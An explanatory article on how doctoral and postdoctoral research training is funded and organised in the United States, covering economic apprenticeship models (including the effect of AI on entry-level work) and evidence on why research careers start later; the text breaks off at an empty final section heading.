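# Doctoral training as joint production of research and researchers

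## How research training is organised and paid for

A PhD, or research doctorate, is the degree that universities award for an original contribution to a field. In the laboratory sciences, students earn it by working for several years in a research group. A principal investigator (PI), usually a professor, heads the group, raises its money and supervises its trainees, who are PhD students or postdocs. Postdocs already have a PhD and hold temporary posts under the PI. The group produces research results and also trains people to do research later. Economists call this joint production, meaning that one activity yields two outputs together, as a flock of sheep yields wool and mutton. A PI can shift the balance between results and training by choosing the projects, as a farmer can shift the balance between wool and mutton by choosing the breed.

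Two annual surveys track research trainees in the United States. The Survey of Earned Doctorates covers people as they finish their doctorates. Its report, *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), counts 58,131 new research doctorates in the 2024 academic year, up from 57,806 the year before. Science and engineering accounted for 79% of them, compared with 66% in 2004. The other survey collects enrolment and employment figures from universities. NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* reports 312,148 doctoral students and 69,877 postdocs in science, engineering and health in 2024, both the highest on record. More than half of those postdocs work in biology and clinical medicine. The survey covers universities and their affiliates, so it excludes most postdocs at companies and in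 government laboratories.

### From admission to a first independent post

A student who wants to become a cell biologist applies to a PhD programme, and a faculty committee admits her on the strength of her grades, recommendation letters and any undergraduate research. In many American programmes, she spends her first year taking courses and doing "rotations", trial periods of some weeks in each of several laboratories. At the end of the year, she and one PI agree that she will join the PI's laboratory, provided the PI has found money for her.

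From then on, her training is an apprenticeship. Shibayama and Kobayashi (2017), in *Impact of Ph.D. training*, summarise earlier observations of laboratories, in which the supervisor identifies the problem and coordinates the work while the student does the downstream tasks, such as experiments. Someone other than her supervisor may teach her at the bench. In the larger Japanese laboratories Shibayama and Kobayashi describe, senior professors often hand some or all of the supervision to junior professors, postdocs or older students.

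When the experiments work, she writes them up as journal articles. In biology, her name usually comes first because she did most of the work, and the PI's comes last, so the same paper counts towards both careers. Her thesis often consists largely of these papers, and a committee of professors examines it. According to NCSES's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, statistical profile*, the median biologist who graduated in 2024 had started the doctoral programme 5.8 years earlier and was 30.4 years old.

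She then most likely becomes a postdoc, usually in a different laboratory and on less pay than industry would offer. This is still officially training, as NCSES defines a postdoc as a temporary position "primarily for gaining additional education and training in research". If she publishes well, she can compete for an assistant professorship. The university gives her start-up money for equipment and a first few salaries, and she has to win her own grants before it runs out. At that point she is a PI and starts choosing projects for other people.

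Computer science departs from this path, and economics differs more. Computer science students often apply with a particular advisor in mind and join that group at once. They publish mainly at conferences, which accept or reject papers within months, and they can skip the postdoc. Economics students typically spend their first two years on courses and examinations, and settle on an advisor only afterwards. Many have no laboratory to join, and they tend to choose their own research question. When they look for work, they rely heavily on one "job-market paper", often written without a co-author.

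The fields also differ in what their graduates do next. The shares below come from counts in NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments, by major field of doctorate* and cover 2024 graduates with a definite post in the United States.

| Field | Postdoc | Academic job | Industry | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 65% | 11% | 18% | 6% |
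| Computer and information sciences | 25% | 21% | 49% | 5% |
| Economics | 25% | 35% | 22% | 18% |

Half of computing graduates go straight to a company, whereas most biologists spend at least a few more years producing papers for a principal investigator. The contrast used to be sharper. NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of research doctorate recipients with definite commitments*, which includes posts abroad, shows that the share of biologists going on to a postdoc fell from 78.3% in 1994 to 64.4% in 2024. The share rose from 14.5% to 25.7% in computing and from 9.5% to 30.1% in the social sciences, which include economics.

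### Who pays, and who chooses the work

Few science students pay for their own PhD. NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students* shows that in 2024, 41.5% of full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health were supported mainly by research assistantships, 23.5% by teaching assistantships, 15.0% by fellowships and 3.5% by traineeships. Another 8.8% mainly supported themselves. A student's source of support may change during the PhD. The cell biologist might draw on departmental money or a training grant in her first year and on her PI's grant after that.

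In a research assistantship, a PI uses a research grant to hire a student to carry out part of the specific project the grant funds. US federal regulations (eCFR) require that the student's activities under a federal award relate to her degree, and that her pay be "conditioned explicitly upon the performance of necessary work". So the PI decides what she works on, within the limits of the funded project. This suits everyone well enough while the grant's work and her thesis coincide. When she wants to pursue an idea outside the grant, she has to find other money or drop it.

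A fellowship goes to a named student. The best-known American one is the Graduate Research Fellowship of the National Science Foundation (NSF). NJIT's *NSF Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)* lists a $37,000 stipend and $16,000 to the university for each of three years. The student can spread those years over five and can move the fellowship to another university after the first. NSF offered 2,500 fellowships for 2026–27, from nearly 14,000 applicants. The holder can usually choose both project and advisor, but a PI still has to accept her, and the fellowship does not cover reagents or microscope time. It also lasts only about half of a typical PhD, so she will probably need an assistantship before or after it. According to AIP (the American Institute of Physics), the White House science office praised the programme in July 2026 for backing "people, not just projects", and called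 in the same document for students to have more power to choose their universities and PIs.

Under a training grant, a department or programme receives the money and picks the trainees. The main American example is the T32 grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH's *Institutional Training Grants* describes its purpose as recruiting people whom "the program leadership" selects. According to NIH's *Institutional Training Funding Considerations and Contacts*, the National Cancer Institute allows a programme up to six trainee places a year and expects teaching and career development alongside the research. Columbia's Irving Institute's *Predoctoral T32 Training Program* requires students to have finished two years of their PhD and to commit full time. They attend a research colloquium and monthly seminars, take courses in research conduct and grant writing, draw up a development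 plan and complete an externship. They still do their research in a PI's laboratory, and the grant leaves them to agree on a project with the PI, provided it fits the programme's theme.

A teaching assistantship pays doctoral students for classroom work, which takes up their time but does not determine their research topic. This partly explains why economists can pick their own questions. In the social sciences, 38.1% of full-time doctoral students are supported mainly by teaching assistantships and only 15.0% by research assistantships. The corresponding figures are 13.2% and 47.1% in biology, and 25.7% and 44.1% in computing.

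Researchers depend more on PIs' grants after the PhD than during it. According to NCSES's *Imputation for nonresponse in totals for postdoctoral appointees*, research grants paid for 42,520 of the 69,877 postdocs in 2024 (61%), fellowships for 6,690 (10%) and traineeships for 3,029 (4%). Most postdocs, like about two in five full-time doctoral students, therefore work on something that a PI proposed to a funder, often before they arrived. It is hard to measure whether this harms or helps their later careers, because funders give fellowships to the applicants who already look best.

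### One year of work, two outputs

Under the eCFR's *Policy guide*, anyone who applies the cost rules for US federal awards must recognise "the dual role of students as both trainees and employees", and the rule extends to postdocs. The same hours of a student's year produce both the paper and the learning, so nobody can assign them to one or the other, though the balance between the two can vary a great deal from project to project.

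Suppose a PI has two projects, and either would take one student one year. In the safe project, the student applies a method the laboratory already uses to a new set of samples. It will certainly yield a paper, and it will teach her almost nothing. In the risky project she builds a new method. It has an even chance of yielding a paper, but whether or not it does, she will come out a better scientist, and will write an extra 0.2 papers in every later year that she does research. (The numbers are invented. Only the comparison matters.)

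A PI who cares only about the laboratory's own output will count the extra papers only for as long as the student stays. If the student stays *T* more years, the safe project is worth 1 paper and the risky one 0.5 + 0.2*T*, so they are equal at two and a half years. With a new student who has five years to go, the risky project is worth 1.5 papers, and even a selfish PI will train her. With a student in her last year, it is worth only 0.5. A PI whose grant comes up for renewal next spring may prefer the safe project in both cases. Real supervisors are less single-minded. The motives that Shibayama and Kobayashi cite from earlier research include the need for students' labour and a moral obligation to educate them.

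The student keeps her skills when she leaves, so she considers her output over her whole career. If she expects twenty more years of research at one paper a year, the safe project brings her lifetime total to 21 papers and the risky one to 24.5 on average, so she should take the risk. But if no one will hire her as a researcher without a paper from this year, the safe project still leads to 21 papers, while the risky one leads to 25 half the time and none the other half, an average of 12.5. She now prefers the safe project because of how employers hire, though her tastes haven't changed. A student who already has a good paper can take the risky project and learn more from it.

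A funder that cares about science as a whole is concerned with how many trainees stay in research, not with whose laboratory the later papers come from. If a fraction *q* of them stay for twenty years, the risky project is worth 0.5 + 4*q* papers, which is more than the safe one if over one student in eight stays. The funder also has less reason than the student to worry about her losing a post, since somebody else will fill it. But a funder will lean towards the safe project if it must show results before its next budget, or if it believes most of its trainees are about to leave research and puts no value on what they do elsewhere.

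### Did this advisor make this student better?

A safe project produces papers that can be counted within a year or two. What a student learns from a risky project shows up much later, often at another institution, when it is hard to tell what the advisor contributed. If a famous advisor's former student becomes very productive, the advisor effect is the difference between what the student achieved and what the same student would have achieved with a different advisor. No one can observe what would have happened with a different advisor, so researchers have to estimate it from other people.

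Selection effects are an obvious danger here, because famous advisors can pick the strongest applicants, who might have flourished anywhere. Shibayama and Kobayashi note that earlier studies found a supervisor's own performance to be a strong predictor of the student's. That would be true whether good researchers teach well or merely choose good students. Their own survey has a similar difficulty. They analysed 5,052 responses from people who left Japanese PhD programmes in 2012, and concluded that the frequency of supervision and the make-up of the supervising team affect later careers and performance. They adjusted for several other factors, but a keen student may both ask for more meetings and publish more, and keenness is hard to record.

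A control group is a set of people who did not receive the thing under study but otherwise resemble those who did. Here it might be students who entered the same department in the same year with similar grades but worked for other advisors. The comparison is less reliable if the groups differ in other ways. Assigning advisors by lottery would make the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody had measured, but departments rarely do this.

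A natural experiment, in which an event that neither the student nor the advisor controls changes what some students receive, can serve the same purpose as a lottery. If an advisor dies suddenly, for instance, researchers can compare the students who had to finish with someone else to students of similar advisors who lived. They must still ask what else the death changed, because the laboratory may also have lost grants and morale.

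A regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off. For example, a department might give first choice of advisor to every student who scores 80 or more on an entrance examination. Students who score 79 and 81 are very similar, but only those with 81 reliably get the advisor they want. If later output jumps at 80, the preferred advisor is probably the reason, since a difference in ability could not easily explain the jump. The method fails if examiners raise the scores of students they favour to get them past the cut-off. Even when it works, the result applies to students near 80, and getting the preferred advisor may help a student who scored 60 or 95 much more or much less.

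## Economic models of training paid for with labour

Estimates of what an advisor adds assume that advisors teach, but it is not obvious why advisors would, since students take their skills with them when they leave. Economists call training general when it is as useful to other employers as to the one who provides it. Research training is mostly general, because someone who learns to design a clean experiment in one laboratory can design one in the next.

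In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker argued that firms in a competitive labour market will not pay for general training. Once training raises a worker's productivity, other firms will offer her a higher wage. Her employer must match the offer or lose her, and cannot recover the cost of the training either way. Becker concluded that workers pay for the training themselves by accepting wages below the value of what they produce while they learn.

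A beginner produces very little, so she has hardly any wage to give up when she has most to learn. Banks won't lend against her future skills because they cannot repossess them. She also cannot credibly promise to repay the teacher later, since by then she will have no reason to stay. Many economists have answered that real labour markets are imperfect, so an employer with few rivals, or with rivals who cannot tell how much a worker has learned, can keep part of the return on training her. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) does not rely on such imperfections. In its model, the trainee stays and works in return for training because the expert has not yet taught her everything.

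### Selling knowledge in instalments

In the model, the expert can pass on any amount of knowledge at any time, at no cost. The trainee has no savings and cannot borrow. She can leave at any time and use what she has learned to produce on her own, and courts will not enforce promises to teach or to pay for teaching. If the expert teaches her everything at the start, she has no reason to pay afterwards.

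Teaching in two instalments solves this. Suppose a graduate of the training produces 100 a year and the interest rate is 25%. The expert first teaches the trainee enough to produce 80, free of charge. A year later her earnings have grown with interest to 100, and the expert asks for all of it in return for teaching her the rest. The remaining knowledge will add 20 to her output in this and every later year, which at 25% interest is worth exactly 100 to her, so she is just willing to pay. The expert starts with enough knowledge to produce 80 because a trainee taught more at the start would keep her money and leave, while one taught less would have less money to hand over.

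With more instalments the expert can do better still, and the mathematics is simplest when teaching is continuous. Let *K* be a graduate's yearly output, *k*(*t*) the trainee's output at time *t*, *r* the rate at which both people discount the future, and *T* the length of the training. Until *T* the expert takes everything the trainee produces. If she leaves at time *t*, she earns *k*(*t*) a year for ever, which is worth *k*(*t*)/*r*. If she stays, she earns nothing until *T* and *K* a year after that, which is worth (*K*/*r*)·exp(−*r*(*T* − *t*)) at time *t*. (Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.) The expert teaches her as much as possible without making her prefer to leave, so the two values are equal:

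*k*(*t*) = *K*·exp(−*r*(*T* − *t*))

Her knowledge therefore grows at the rate *r* until it reaches *K*. It starts from *K*·exp(−*rT*), which the expert has to give away because she has nothing to pay with. Since her output grows at the same rate at which the expert discounts it, every year of it has the same value at the outset, and *T* years are worth

*K*·*T*·exp(−*rT*)

to the expert. A longer training adds years of free labour but lowers the output of each, as the trainee has to start from less. The derivative with respect to *T* is *K*·exp(−*rT*)·(1 − *rT*), which is zero when *T* = 1/*r*. The starting gift is then *K*/*e*, or 37% of the full stock. Garicano and Rayo work in separate periods and get the same result, except that their training lasts one period more because the trainee cannot pay in the first. In the published version, Garicano and Rayo (2017) call it the "1/e rule".

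At a discount rate of 20% a year, the expert prefers training to last five years. The table compares this with other lengths. Values are in years of a graduate's output, discounted to the start of training. Teaching everything at once would create a value of 5.00.

| Length of training | Trainee starts at | Expert's gain | Trainee's gain | Lost through slow teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all taught at once) | 100% | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
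| 1 year | 82% | 0.82 | 4.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 years | 67% | 1.34 | 3.35 | 0.31 |
| 5 years | 37% | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.32 |
| 10 years | 14% | 1.35 | 0.68 | 2.97 |

The five-year training loses about a quarter of the possible value. Some of the delay may be necessary if teaching has a cost. Suppose taking on a trainee costs the expert one year of a graduate's output. Sixteen months of training would cover that cost, but the expert still does best by taking five years. Patience lengthens the delay, because a patient trainee will work longer for the same reward. At a 5% discount rate, training lasts twenty years. Rayo told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that a master might take ten years to teach what a novice could learn in one or two.

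With a lone expert, a trainee's savings speed up her training only if they exceed what she gains from it. In the table she comes out of a five-year training 1.84 ahead, so the expert can demand up to that amount at the start and still teach at the same speed. When Garicano and Rayo let experts compete for trainees, in a version with at most two instalments, even a small sum speeds up the training. Training is also shorter when the knowledge is less portable. If half its value depends on a machine that the expert owns, the same reasoning gives two and a half years instead of five, because the expert can finish early and the trainee will still pay to use the machine.

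### Overwork and menial tasks

An expert can also make the trainee work harder in return for training. In Fudenberg and Rayo's *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (2019), the expert sets the trainee's hours and divides them between skilled and menial work. Learning makes her better at skilled work but not at menial work, which can be any task, even a difficult one, that doesn't use what she came to learn. In a laboratory, menial work would include washing glassware and running an assay that she already knew when she arrived.

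An expert who maximises profit makes the trainee work past the point where the burden of an extra hour on her exceeds the value of what it produces. This overwork is greatest at the start and falls to zero by graduation. Heavy work planned for the fourth year makes staying less attractive then and in every earlier year, so the expert has to teach her less throughout that time to keep her from leaving. Heavy work in the first month has little such effect because almost no training precedes it. The menial work therefore comes first, and its share falls further as her skilled work becomes more valuable.

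If only the menial work is excessive, training still lasts 1/*r* years. It is shorter if the expert also demands too much skilled work, because long hours of skilled work are worth more when the trainee knows more. In an example from an earlier draft by Fudenberg and Rayo (2017), with skilled work alone and 1/*r* equal to twenty years, training takes about ten and a half years. A cap on hours raises that to about twelve. Limits on hours can therefore slow the teaching, and limits on length can increase the overwork. Fudenberg and Rayo find that efficient regulation needs both a cap on length and a cap on effort that varies over time.

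Fudenberg and Rayo's evidence is suggestive. One study they cite found that surgical residents in American hospitals worked an average of 98 hours a week, about 20 of them on menial tasks. Weekly hours fell only from around 100 for first-year residents to 95 for chief residents. They also give the example of postdocs. In the life sciences, postdocs worked an average of 53 hours a week for about $16 an hour in 2012. They quote the economist Paula Stephan's estimate that staff scientists would cost 50 to 100% more.

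Long hours have other possible causes, such as a wish to impress the boss or to learn faster. Fudenberg and Rayo reply that someone in a hurry to learn would avoid menial work, and that a wish to impress doesn't clearly explain why menial work declines over the years. The reply is fair, but menial work would also decline in a laboratory that always gave the dullest job to the newest arrival, even if nobody had calculated how much work to demand in return for training.

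### A fast phase and a slow phase

A subject such as cell biology takes time to teach, however willing the teacher. *Working to learn* (Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2021) therefore limits how fast a trainee can learn. A trainee with knowledge *X* who makes effort *a* produces *f*(*X*) + *a* and can learn at a rate of at most *L*(*X*, *a*), though the expert can choose to teach more slowly. The trainee prefers a steady income to a rising one, so she would like some pay from the beginning.

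The expert also faces a participation constraint. At every moment, staying must offer the trainee at least as much as she could get by leaving with her present knowledge, whether she would work alone, join another master or move to a related industry. The offer must also be better than her best alternative before she starts.

Every efficient contract then has two phases. In the fast phase the trainee learns as quickly as she can, on a constant wage. She is better off staying than leaving, because the expert's priority is to make her productive. In the slow phase the expert teaches her just fast enough to keep her, and takes the rest of the gain. Her wage rises towards what a graduate earns and her effort falls, until she graduates with all the expert's knowledge.

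Competition between experts shortens the slow phase of teaching but never removes it. An expert who has to bid for a trainee will pay her more than she produces in the early years, which is in effect a loan. No contract obliges her to repay it, but the expert can recover it by holding back the last part of the teaching. Even the contract that is best for the trainee includes some slow teaching, because otherwise she would have to live on very little at the start. A fifth-year student who spends her days on things she can already do may be repaying the amount by which her stipend exceeded her output in the first year.

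Fudenberg and colleagues show that, by setting a minimum wage and a maximum effort for each stage of training, a regulator can bring about any efficient contract that does not leave the expert with a loss. The regulator needs no rules about teaching or the length of training. This is useful because regulators can observe a trainee's pay and hours more easily than what she learns in a month. An expert who must pay the minimum wage and cannot demand more effort can raise profits only by making the trainee more productive.

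Fudenberg and colleagues mention PhD programmes as an example. Students first spend nearly all their time learning, with plenty of faculty attention and a stipend. After they advance to candidacy, they may get work such as grading or "menial laboratory work", which benefits the university and can distract them from learning. Fudenberg and colleagues give no data to support this example. It fits economics, where students take two years of courses, better than biology, where much of any fast phase of learning takes place in the laboratory.

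### When AI can do the beginner's work

A trainee who exchanges work for training has less to offer if a machine can do that work more cheaply. *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent, uses law firms as an example. A firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts, which covers her salary and leaves something for the partners who train her. If AI reviews the contracts, she has nothing to offer in exchange for training that year. In Becker's account, firms declined to train people whom rivals would poach, and Garicano adds a second reason to decline, which is that juniors no longer produce anything of value while they learn.

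*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to the apprenticeship model. AI raises the skill a trainee needs before she is useful, because she must do better than AI on its own. It may also make fully trained people more productive. The paper combines these effects in the "expertise leverage ratio", which is a graduate's output with AI's help divided by AI's output alone. If the ratio is above *e*, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI, and its length does not change. If the ratio is below *e*, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI can make training collapse.

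Let *K* now be the graduate's output with AI and *A* the output of AI alone. A trainee who produces less than *A* cannot sell her labour, so the expert must start her at *A* or higher. The expert would like to start her at *K*/*e*, where *e* comes from the derivation above. When *K*/*A* is greater than *e*, this starting point is above *A*, and training takes 1/*r* years as before. When *K*/*A* is less than *e*, the expert has to start her at *A*. Her output then grows at rate *r* and reaches *K* in ln(*K*/*A*)/*r* years, which is less than 1/*r*, and the expert gains *A*·ln(*K*/*A*)/*r*. The 2013 paper covers a similar case, in which a novice can already produce more than *K*/*e* on arrival, so she receives no gift and trains for a shorter time.

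Some invented values of *K* and *A*, again at a 20% discount rate, give a sense of the sizes involved.

| Graduate's output (*K*) | AI's output alone (*A*) | Leverage ratio | Length of training | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No AI | – | 5.0 years | 184 |
| 200 | 50 | 4 | 5.0 years | 368 |
| 200 | 100 | 2 | 3.5 years | 347 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 3.5 years | 173 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 89 |
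| 100 | 95 | 1.05 | 3 months | 24 |

A ratio above *e* is sufficient for training to survive, but not necessary. If AI doubles a graduate's output to 200 and can produce 100 by itself, the ratio is only 2, yet the expert earns nearly twice as much as before AI. Training stops when the expert's gain falls below the cost of taking on a trainee. With a cost of 100, training would stop in the cases in the last two rows.

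The threshold also depends on how one values a trainee who is only slightly better than AI. The derivation counts her whole output, but an employer who can get *A* free from a machine might pay only for the difference. The expert could then sell only *K* − *A*, for a gain of (*K* − *A*)/(*re*). With *K* at 100 and *A* at 30, that is 129 instead of 184, even though the ratio *K*/*A* is above 3. Under this assumption, any advance in AI that does not also help graduates makes training less profitable, and a ratio of *e* is no longer a threshold.

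In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo suggests several remedies. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some time after their training, governments could subsidise apprenticeships, or universities could bring students above AI's level before they start work. Rayo thinks the last proposal is the most reasonable, but it moves the problem to universities. That may be fine for undergraduate teaching, which students or taxpayers fund with money, but less so for a PhD, which is itself an apprenticeship where students receive training largely in exchange for their work.

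*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide 2025) presents a model in which novices do routine tasks alongside experts and pick up skills that nobody has written down. In the model, firms automate too many of these tasks because they ignore the benefit to later generations. Ide calculates that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower long-run growth in US output per person by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35. For these estimates, Ide assumes that about two-thirds of growth comes from passing on such skills, and leaves out any new ideas that AI produces.

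Ide accepts that automating a task that teaches nothing does not harm growth. In Fudenberg and Rayo's model it could, because a trainee may do menial work in exchange for training even if she learns nothing from the work itself. If robots washed the laboratory's glassware, for example, the PI in their model might take fewer students.

### How well the models fit a university laboratory

A principal investigator benefits from doctoral students' work mainly through papers, which help to win the next grant. The models' algebra works as well for papers as for money, but universities differ from the models in ways that change the results.

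The most obvious difference is that an outside funder usually pays the stipend. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a trainee with better alternatives at the start gets a longer phase of fast teaching and a shorter phase of slow teaching. A fellow, who can often move her money to another laboratory, should therefore get more fast teaching than a research assistant. The source of the stipend also changes the effect of regulation. Raising the minimum stipend gives a PI a reason to teach quickly if the money comes out of the PI's own grant, which also has to cover reagents and other students. If a fellowship pays the increase, the PI loses nothing by teaching slowly.

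The student also gets credit for her work in the laboratory, because her name is on the papers. Let *s* be that credit as a share of what she would get for the same work alone. Since she earns it during training, her knowledge has to grow at only *r*(1 − *s*) to keep her there. Repeating the derivation gives a best length for the PI of −ln(1 − *s*)/(*rs*). With *s* at one half and *r* at 20%, the student is better off even though training lasts 6.9 years instead of 5, and she starts at 50% of full knowledge instead of 37%. Generous authorship and long PhDs may therefore go together.

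A PI may also gain from what former students achieve. Garicano and Rayo consider a similar case, in which a senior lawyer's firm gains in reputation as a junior partner's skill grows. If the PI gains a fraction *g* of everything the student produces, during training and afterwards, the best length of training becomes 1/(*r*(1 + *g*)). If *g* is one quarter, training that would have taken five years takes four. The fraction can also be negative, because a former student may compete with the PI for the same grants and discoveries. If *g* is minus one fifth, the five years become six and a quarter. One would expect PIs in a small, crowded specialty to hold back more than PIs whose students go on to work on many different topics.

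The models fit doctoral training least well in what they assume about leaving. Their trainee can leave at any time and use what she has learned, but a doctoral student who leaves in her fourth year has no PhD and perhaps no recommendation letter. Her PI can teach her everything in the second year and still expect her to stay, so the main reason for slow teaching is much weaker. Postdocs are closer to the trainee in the models because they already have the degree, although they need letters too.

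The length of training is poor evidence for or against these models. At a discount rate of 17%, the predicted length, 1/*r*, matches the 5.8 years of the median American biology PhD, but unless *r* is measured separately, some rate can be found to fit any length. When students learn during those years is more informative. In Garicano and Rayo's model, a trainee learns most at the end. Over a five-year training, her output rises by 8% of *K* in the first year and by 18% in the last. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, learning slows to nothing as graduation approaches, unless the PI gains something when she leaves, such as a place for a new student. Yearly records of which techniques students can carry out alone would help to decide between the two models. Surveys of who chooses the projects in Japanese laboratories are a partial substitute.

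PIs might also teach slowly simply because they are busy. The models assume that teaching takes none of a PI's time, so they cannot be used to distinguish a PI who withholds knowledge from one who has no time to pass it on. A university could test this by relieving some randomly chosen PIs of their lecturing. Their students should learn faster if lack of time is the problem, but little should change if the PIs were holding back on purpose.

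The predictions about alternatives and menial work are easier to test with existing kinds of data. One test is a regression discontinuity comparing narrow winners and losers of a fellowship competition. If the model of Fudenberg and colleagues is right, the winners should spend less time on work they have already mastered, and perhaps graduate sooner. Time diaries could show whether the share of menial work falls over a PhD. The evidence would be more convincing if the share also fell in laboratories with no new arrivals to take over that work.

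Testing the leverage ratio in a laboratory requires estimates of what AI can do there alone and what a fully trained researcher can do with it. Measurements of AI on trainees' tasks can supply the first estimate. The PI's costs also matter. When a fellowship pays the stipend, a student's work has to make up for only the PI's time and the laboratory's expenses, so PIs could keep taking fellows after they had stopped hiring research assistants.

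## Career data on why training has grown longer

In the apprenticeship models, training is slow because the expert gains from holding the trainee back. Another possible explanation is that students have more to learn than their teachers did. The economist Benjamin Jones developed this idea in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a person must learn before adding something new to a field. For example, if one generation must learn three results to discover a fourth, the next must learn four to discover a fifth.

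### How long to study, and how widely

In Jones's theory, each generation chooses how long to study and how broad an expertise to acquire. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, links the two choices with a simple equation:

*E* = *bD*

Here *E* is the time spent in training, *D* is the distance to the frontier of knowledge and *b* is the breadth of a person's expertise at the frontier. Suppose a chemist needs six years to reach the frontier in one topic. Nine years of study will take her there in one and a half topics. If the distance grows to eight years, she can study for twelve years to keep the same breadth, or stop at nine and cover little more than one topic. She might compromise on ten years and 1.25 topics. A project that spans three topics, which once took two people, would then take 2.4. So as the frontier moves away, researchers start later, specialize more narrowly and work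 in larger teams, and the size of each change depends on how long they choose to train.

To choose *E*, a researcher who wants to contribute as much as possible over her lifetime weighs better research later against research now. Let *f*(*E*) be the value of her education to her research, *g*(*a*) her natural ability at age *a*, and *T* the age at which she stops. She keeps studying until

*f*′(*E*) × (her total ability from *E* to *T*) = *f*(*E*) × *g*(*E*)

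The left side is what a little more study adds to all her later work, and the right side is the research she gives up while she studies.

In an invented example, years are counted from age 18, a researcher works until 63 (so *T* is 45), and her ability is constant. The first *m* years of study cover preliminaries that are useless on their own, and *f*(*E*) equals (*E* − *m*) to the power 0.1. The best length of training is then (*m* + 4.5)/1.1 years. Raising the preliminaries from two years to eight lengthens her training from 5.9 years to 11.4 and lowers her lifetime output by about 15%. Adding ten years to her working life instead would lengthen her training by only 0.9 years, so longer lives are a weak explanation for longer training, at least in this example. Jones adds that a ten-year-old in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, an age after which great discoveries are uncommon.

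The burden also affects economic growth. In lecture slides for NBER, the National Bureau of Economic Research, Jones lets training time grow in proportion to the stock of knowledge *A*, while the distance to the frontier grows as *A* to the power δ. If δ is above 1, breadth has to shrink. The long-run growth rate of knowledge is

(1 − σ) × (growth in the number of researchers) / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1))

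where σ measures how much researchers get in one another's way, χ how much old ideas help with new ones, and β how much a researcher's output depends on breadth. With χ at 0.5 and β at 1, raising δ from 1 to 1.5 halves the growth rate. A country could keep adding researchers and see no acceleration, even if every discovery made the next one easier for somebody who had mastered it.

### Inventors and Nobel laureates

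Jones tested the theory on American patents from 1975 to 2000. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade. Team size rose by more than 10% a decade, and inventors became less likely to switch technological areas between patents.

These trends are more persuasive together than separately. People might study longer because they are richer or because employers want more degrees, and they might specialise because larger teams allow it. But if they study longer and still become more specialised, then *D*, which is *E* divided by *b*, must have risen. This inference depends on how well switching between patent classes measures breadth, since an inventor whose employer keeps her on one product will look like a specialist however broad her knowledge is.

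Jones also compared fields and found that inventors in those with a deeper stock of knowledge specialised more and worked in larger teams, but made their first invention at about the same age as inventors in other fields. The 2009 model allows for this because people can choose their field. If one field demanded many more years of study for the same reward, newcomers would avoid it, so people in deeper fields specialise more narrowly instead of training much longer. This makes the theory harder to refute with data on training time alone, because the burden of knowledge may be growing even in a field where training has not lengthened.

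Jones collected the ages at which 544 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics did their prize-winning research, and added 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology. Over the twentieth century, the average age at achievement rose by five or six years, or about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth. Part of this rise occurred only because the population grew older. Jones used census data to adjust for that in the American part of the sample, and estimated that the average age at which these people became active innovators rose from 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000. Their productivity after middle age barely changed. Other things equal, the later start reduced a person's lifetime potential for innovation by about 30%.

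Training accounts for at least part of the delay. The age at which laureates received their highest degree rose by about four years per century, roughly half as much as the age at which active careers began. The world wars also provide a natural experiment. Laureates who were between their undergraduate and graduate degrees when either war broke out received their doctorates about two years late. Jones concludes that they had to make up the lost training. But universities' insistence on a PhD would have produced the same delay even if the missed courses had taught them nothing they needed.

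Physics is better evidence that knowledge itself matters. The ages at which laureates earned their PhDs and did their prize-winning work both fell early in the century, reached a minimum in the late 1920s and then rose. Quantum mechanics was new then, and a young physicist could reach the frontier without mastering much of the older theory. No other prize field shows the same dip. The forum essay *Against the burden of knowledge* uses such cases to make a general objection. Astronomers who replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses, for example, did not need to learn the epicycles of the older Ptolemaic system. Jones's theory can accommodate such revolutions, which reduce *D*, but the steady rise in age elsewhere suggests that they are rare.

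### Years before and after the PhD

American biomedical researchers have been starting independent careers later, and the doctorate itself explains little of the delay. Antman, Gorelik and colleagues (2021) followed researchers who won their first R01, the standard NIH grant for an independent research project, from the National Cancer Institute between 1990 and 2016. Winning an R01 is a common sign that a scientist has become an independent investigator. Age at PhD rose only slightly over this period, but the median time from PhD to first R01 doubled from 6 years to 12, and the median age at the award rose from 36 to 43.

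About two-thirds of the extra time, or about four years, passed before the scientists first applied for an R01. The other two years or so passed between the first application and the first award. Antman and colleagues had no data on how much of the four years the scientists spent as postdocs, looking for faculty jobs, setting up laboratories or doing something else, so it would be a mistake to count all four as training.

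The rise has since stopped. According to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), the agency-wide median age at a first R01 or comparable grant was 42 or 43 in every year from 2021 to 2025. For PhD holders without a medical degree, it was 41 throughout. Antman and colleagues date the levelling-off among cancer researchers to the early 2000s.

The median age can stay at 42 even if becoming a PI gets harder, because it covers only those who succeed. If the people who would have waited longest give up instead, the chance of ever winning a grant falls but the median may not rise. The number who succeeded fell from 2,254 in 2024 to 1,735 in 2025, partly because NIH began paying for more grants in full at the outset, which left less money for new ones.

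### Which explanation fits which delay

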